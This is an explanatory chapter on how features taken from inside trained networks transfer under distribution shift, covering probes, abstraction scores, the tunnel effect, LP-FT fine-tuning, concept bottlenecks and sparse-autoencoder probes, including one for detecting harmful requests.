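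## Features taken from inside trained networks

People chose most of the abstract inputs described so far, from keypoints to relative humidity to families of functions. A trained network also computes its own abstract descriptions. In an image classifier, for example, the first layer transforms the pixels, and each later layer transforms the outputs of the one before. A designer can take the outputs of any layer, called features, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a learned weight and compare the sum with a threshold.

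Let $\varphi_\ell(x)$ be the features at layer $\ell$. One can compute $\varphi_{\ell+1}(x)$ from $\varphi_\ell(x)$ but usually not the reverse, so later layers are coarser. By the data-processing inequality, they never contain more information about the answer than earlier ones. Linear probes still tend to be more accurate at later layers on the task the network learned, because each layer rearranges the information so that a linear rule can use more of it.

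Researchers use "OOD accuracy" for two different tests of such features. In the first, which is the usual sense of the term, they train a probe on familiar data and test it, unchanged, on shifted data with the same possible labels. In the second, they train a new probe on a new dataset, usually with new classes, and test it on more examples from that dataset. There is no shift between the new probe's training and test data, and its accuracy shows whether the network's features contain what the new task needs. Unstable detail in the features can cause errors in the first test, but a probe retrained on the new dataset can learn to ignore it.

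### Directions that keep their meaning

Later layers are often called more abstract because they represent a concept in the same way in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give this idea a measure. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the difference between its average features for red squares and for red circles, and $u_{\text{blue}}$ the same difference for blue ones. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine of the angle between them:

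$$\alpha=\frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}.$$

A score of 1 means that changing a circle into a square moves the features in the same direction whatever the colour. The score predicts how well a probe transfers. If a probe learns shape from red examples alone, its error on blue ones is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

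where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the blue examples along the probe's direction. If the average blue square and circle are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2% for a score of 1, 16% for 0.5 and 50% for 0.

This tests a fixed probe under shift, except that the formula assumes someone has moved the probe's threshold to the midpoint between blue squares and blue circles. Finding that midpoint takes some knowledge of the blue data, so a probe transferred without any adjustment could do worse.

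For a simplified network with $L$ hidden layers and no nonlinear steps, Yang and colleagues derived the score that the last hidden layer reaches after long training:

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha=\frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x+\frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y .$$

Here $\alpha_x$ is the score of the raw inputs and $\alpha_y$ is the score of the training targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce. With $\alpha_x=0.2$ and $\alpha_y=0.8$, the last layer's score is 0.57 for one hidden layer, 0.73 for four and 0.77 for nine. Adding layers therefore makes the arrangement of the features less like that of the inputs and more like that of the targets. If the targets were less abstract than the inputs, more layers would lower the score.

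Scores also rose from layer to layer in small image networks with ordinary nonlinear layers, and deeper networks ended with higher scores. The score rose through the layers of DINOv3, a large vision transformer, as well.

The theory also predicts that the nonlinear function in each layer lowers the score. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, with 18 bilingual concepts such as the difference between English words and their Spanish translations. Removing the nonlinear function just before the measured layer raised the score for all 18. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

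### The tunnel effect

A layer that works well for the network's own task may work poorly for other tasks. In 2023, Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on every layer of image classifiers, using the original dataset and others. Accuracy on the original dataset kept rising through the layers, but accuracy on the other datasets rose at first and then fell quickly. They called the early layers the extractor and the later ones the tunnel.

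This probably happens because the tunnel compresses each class. A network that sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe can give all ripe tomatoes nearly the same features in its last layers. Ripeness is then easy to read from those features, but they hold little information that a new probe could use to identify a tomato's variety.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, examined how general the effect is. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or 100 classes of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes. For each network and new dataset, they divided the accuracy of a probe on the last layer before the output by that of a probe on the best layer. A network with 45% accuracy at the last layer and 60% at the best, for instance, retained 75% of its performance. Based on the average ratio over eight new datasets, 39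 networks had a strong tunnel (less than 80% retained), 13 a medium one, 8 a weak one and 4 practically none.

The table shows how much performance the networks retained on average in paired comparisons.

| Change to the network or its training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips added to the training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Pooling removed from the first two stages | 64.9% | 84.4% |
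| Depth increased from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |

Dividing 10,000 training images among 100 classes instead of 10 also made the tunnel much weaker, but adding images to each class made little difference. A network that has to separate more classes presumably has to preserve more distinctions, some of which a new task can use.

Image resolution affected where the tunnel began. In one 17-layer network, it covered layers 9 to 16 when the training images were 32 by 32 pixels, but only layers 13 to 16 when they were 224 by 224. Pooling merges neighbouring positions, so removing it early also preserves spatial detail. Both results conflict with the idea that detail hurts performance far from the training data. However, the probes learned from labelled examples of each new dataset, so they could ignore any detail that didn't help.

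The tunnel effect appeared in every network trained on CIFAR, but it was absent from six of eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet and weak in the other two, both versions of ResNet-50. Harun and colleagues therefore propose that more varied training data make the extractor longer, until no tunnel is left.

None of this shows that compression harms the original task under shift. A tunnel that discarded the conveyor belt's colour could make the ripeness classifier more robust, even if it made the features useless for identifying belts.

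### Forecasting transfer from familiar data

Compression can be measured without any data from the new task. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, treat each class as a cloud of points in the last layer's features. They ask how many random combinations of the features it takes to separate the classes at least half the time. If there are $P$ classes, this number is

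$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ reflects how many directions the examples of a class vary in, giving more weight to examples that matter for separating the classes. The radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the spread of the class's examples. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1, and approaches 0 when the network compresses each class to a single point.

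Halving the effective dimension halves $N_{\text{crit}}$, which makes the familiar classes easier to separate. But among networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, those with low dimension and low utility did worse when new probes had to recognise CIFAR-100 or ImageNet classes. All the networks had between 88% and 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, and this accuracy predicted transfer only weakly.

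The researchers then compared older and newer sets of weights for published ImageNet networks. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 designs, the effective dimension and utility favoured the same set, and that set did better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) on nine new datasets. The newer set did better in only 40 of the 126. In one design, RegNet X 1.6GF, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy on aircraft types from 40.4% to 23.0%.

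The forecast's 73% accuracy is only a little better than always choosing the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The two measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs. On the two largest vision transformers, they were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

These measures did not predict accuracy on corrupted images of the familiar classes, a test that uses the network's own fixed classifier. Accuracy on familiar images was the best predictor in that test, although it sometimes failed. Chou and colleagues conclude that the link between compression and poor transfer is specific to new classes. The measures are therefore a poor basis for choosing a network that will see the same classes in worse light.

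### Frozen and fine-tuned features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied how a shift affects a fixed classifier. They took networks pretrained on large image collections and adapted them to a task in two ways. The first freezes the features and trains only a linear classifier on them, so the features act as an abstraction map chosen before the task, like the vision networks that extract keypoints for robots. The second, fine-tuning, also adjusts the features to fit the training data.

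The researchers used no shifted data for training or for choosing settings. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Test data | Fine-tuned features | Frozen features |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, average of six datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the CIFAR-10 collection | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the ImageNet collection | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
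| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions of objects | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs likely to fool classifiers | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| DomainNet, from sketches to photographs and other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Shifted data, average of ten test sets | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Fine-tuning did better than frozen features on familiar data and on the two repeats, which are the mildest shifts, but worse on the other eight test sets. The claim about detail predicts this pattern if fine-tuning is seen as letting the network use more detail from the training data. On DomainNet, the frozen features did better even on familiar sketches (89.4% compared with 84.5%), possibly because that training set was small.

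Kumar and colleagues give an explanation that doesn't involve unstable cues. Suppose the correct answer is $2x_1+2x_2$ and pretraining has produced the single feature $x_1+x_2$. In the task's training data, $x_1$ varies and $x_2$ is always zero. A classifier trained on the frozen feature learns to multiply it by 2, which gives the correct answer for all values of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the feature at the same time. If the multiplier starts at zero and training proceeds in tiny steps, it ends at about 1.25 and the feature becomes $1.6x_1+x_2$. Their product, $2x_1+1.25x_2$, fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ varies, because training changed only the feature's coefficient on $x_1$.

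In the example, if the multiplier is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, the error is zero and nothing changes. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on frozen features first and then fine-tuned the whole network. This method, called LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), reached 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, both higher than either method alone. It also kept the advantage of fine-tuning under a mild shift, reaching 93.5% on CIFAR-10.1.

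Measurements on one dataset of animal photographs partly support the explanation. LP-FT moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. But the theory attributes the damage to fine-tuning moving features farther for familiar images than for shifted ones, and that difference was small (0.0188 versus 0.0167). Even when stopped early, at the point of highest accuracy on the shifted data, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for frozen features.

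Frozen features have an advantage only if pretraining produced good ones. With an older, weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning was more accurate than using frozen features on both the familiar animal photographs (96% compared with 92%) and the shifted ones (71% compared with 66%). Kumar and colleagues also mention a concurrent method from Wortsman and colleagues that combines a pretrained network's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which also reduces the trade-off between familiar and shifted accuracy. The drop in OOD accuracy therefore comes from the training method, and designers can avoid much of it without giving up accuracy on familiar data.

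### Named concepts as a bottleneck

A designer can also decide what a layer should represent. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict a bird's attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from a photograph, and then to name the species from these predictions alone. The final step can't use the background directly, because the background is not one of the attributes.

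On ordinary photographs, the best of these models named about 80% of the birds correctly, roughly two percentage points less than a standard network. The researchers then trained the models on images where each species had its own kind of background, and changed which background went with which species for the test. On this test, the bottleneck model was right about 52% of the time and the standard network about 37%.

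The small loss on familiar data and larger gain after the shift match the argument for abstraction. But the protection is incomplete, because the part of the network that predicts the attributes still receives the whole photograph. It probably relies less on the background because many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds even when each species appears against only one. An attribute unique to one species would not have this protection, since it would appear only against that species' background. The method also requires people to label the attributes in the training data and to choose attributes that together distinguish the species.

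### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such concepts without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one (the numbers in one of its layers). It turns these activations into a much longer list in which only a few entries are non-zero, then rebuilds them from that list. The entries are called latents, and many of them respond to something a person can name. For example, one latent found in the language model Gemma 2 responds to mentions of living rooms.

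A probe that uses only a few latents should have less opportunity to rely on unstable cues than one that uses all the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no text tasks. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the latents whose average values differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128 latents, and compared it with standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

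When familiar data was plentiful, adding latent-based probes to the available options slightly lowered the score. These probes also gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The researchers prepared shifted test sets for eight tasks, for instance by changing the language of the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On these sets, probes on raw activations usually generalised better than the latent-based ones.

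Some of the selected latents were irrelevant to the task. The top eight for detecting the phrase "living room" included one that responds to materials used in scientific experiments. The researchers asked another language model to rank the eight by relevance from written descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant one improved the ROC-AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. Choosing latents by how well they separate the training examples can evidently select unstable cues, just as training on raw activations can.

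Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for a single task, detecting whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. The shifted test used other datasets, new jailbreaks (phrasings designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests), and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. A linear probe on the raw activations had an ROC-AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. Probes on around 20 latents were also nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on shifted ones.

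The team had expected the opposite. A further test suggests one reason for the result. They trained linear probes on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt from its latents, which differed from the original activations only in what the autoencoder had lost. This lowered the ROC-AUC by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones. The lost detail mattered much more away from the training distribution than near it, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the claim about detail were true.

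The experiment favoured the raw activations in two ways. Their score was so close to perfect that the latents could at best have matched it. The team had also used the latents to clean the data. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which the team noticed because a latent that responds to question marks separated the two groups very well. Without this cleaning, the probe on raw activations might have learned to detect question marks. Smith and colleagues suggest that latents may therefore be more useful for finding unstable cues in data than as inputs to a classifier.

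Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) gives a counter-example. The company trained probes to find names, addresses and other personal details in messages to an online assistant. To protect privacy, it trained them on artificial messages, then tested them on real users' messages in English and Japanese. Probes on latents lost much less accuracy on the real messages than probes on raw activations. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did equally well at marking the exact extent of each detail, and better at finding at least half of it.

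Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so the result needs independent confirmation. The company suggests that its distribution shift may have been larger than those in earlier studies, which would fit the claim about detail, but nobody has measured the shifts on a common scale. Its autoencoder also had fewer latents relative to the size of the activations, and its probes classified individual words or parts of words instead of whole prompts. Any of these differences could explain the result.

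The negative findings leave open whether a probe on a few well-chosen concepts would generalise better, because current autoencoders may not find the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

### Seventeen ways to learn a representation

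If neither depth nor sparsity reliably produces a robust description, another training method might. Schott and colleagues used image sets with controllable factors, which allow a direct test because the true factors behind every image are known. They trained models with 17 representation-learning methods, some using no labels, some using partial information about the factors, and some using full labels. Several methods aimed to represent each factor in a separate part of the features.

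All 17 performed poorly when the test required new values or new combinations of factors, regardless of their design or amount of supervision. They also generalised less well on realistic images than on simple artificial ones. Representing size separately in the features doesn't help if the network has learned to detect size only within its training range.

This fits the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which training moves the features towards the arrangement of the targets. Training rewards a network only for keeping the distinctions its task requires, so the abstraction it learns suits that task. The frozen features in Kumar and colleagues' experiments did well on sketches and artistic renditions because their pretraining task was broader than the one they were later used for. Whether a layer will help under a particular shift therefore depends on which distinctions the network learned,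 and on whether its training included variation in whatever the shift changes.
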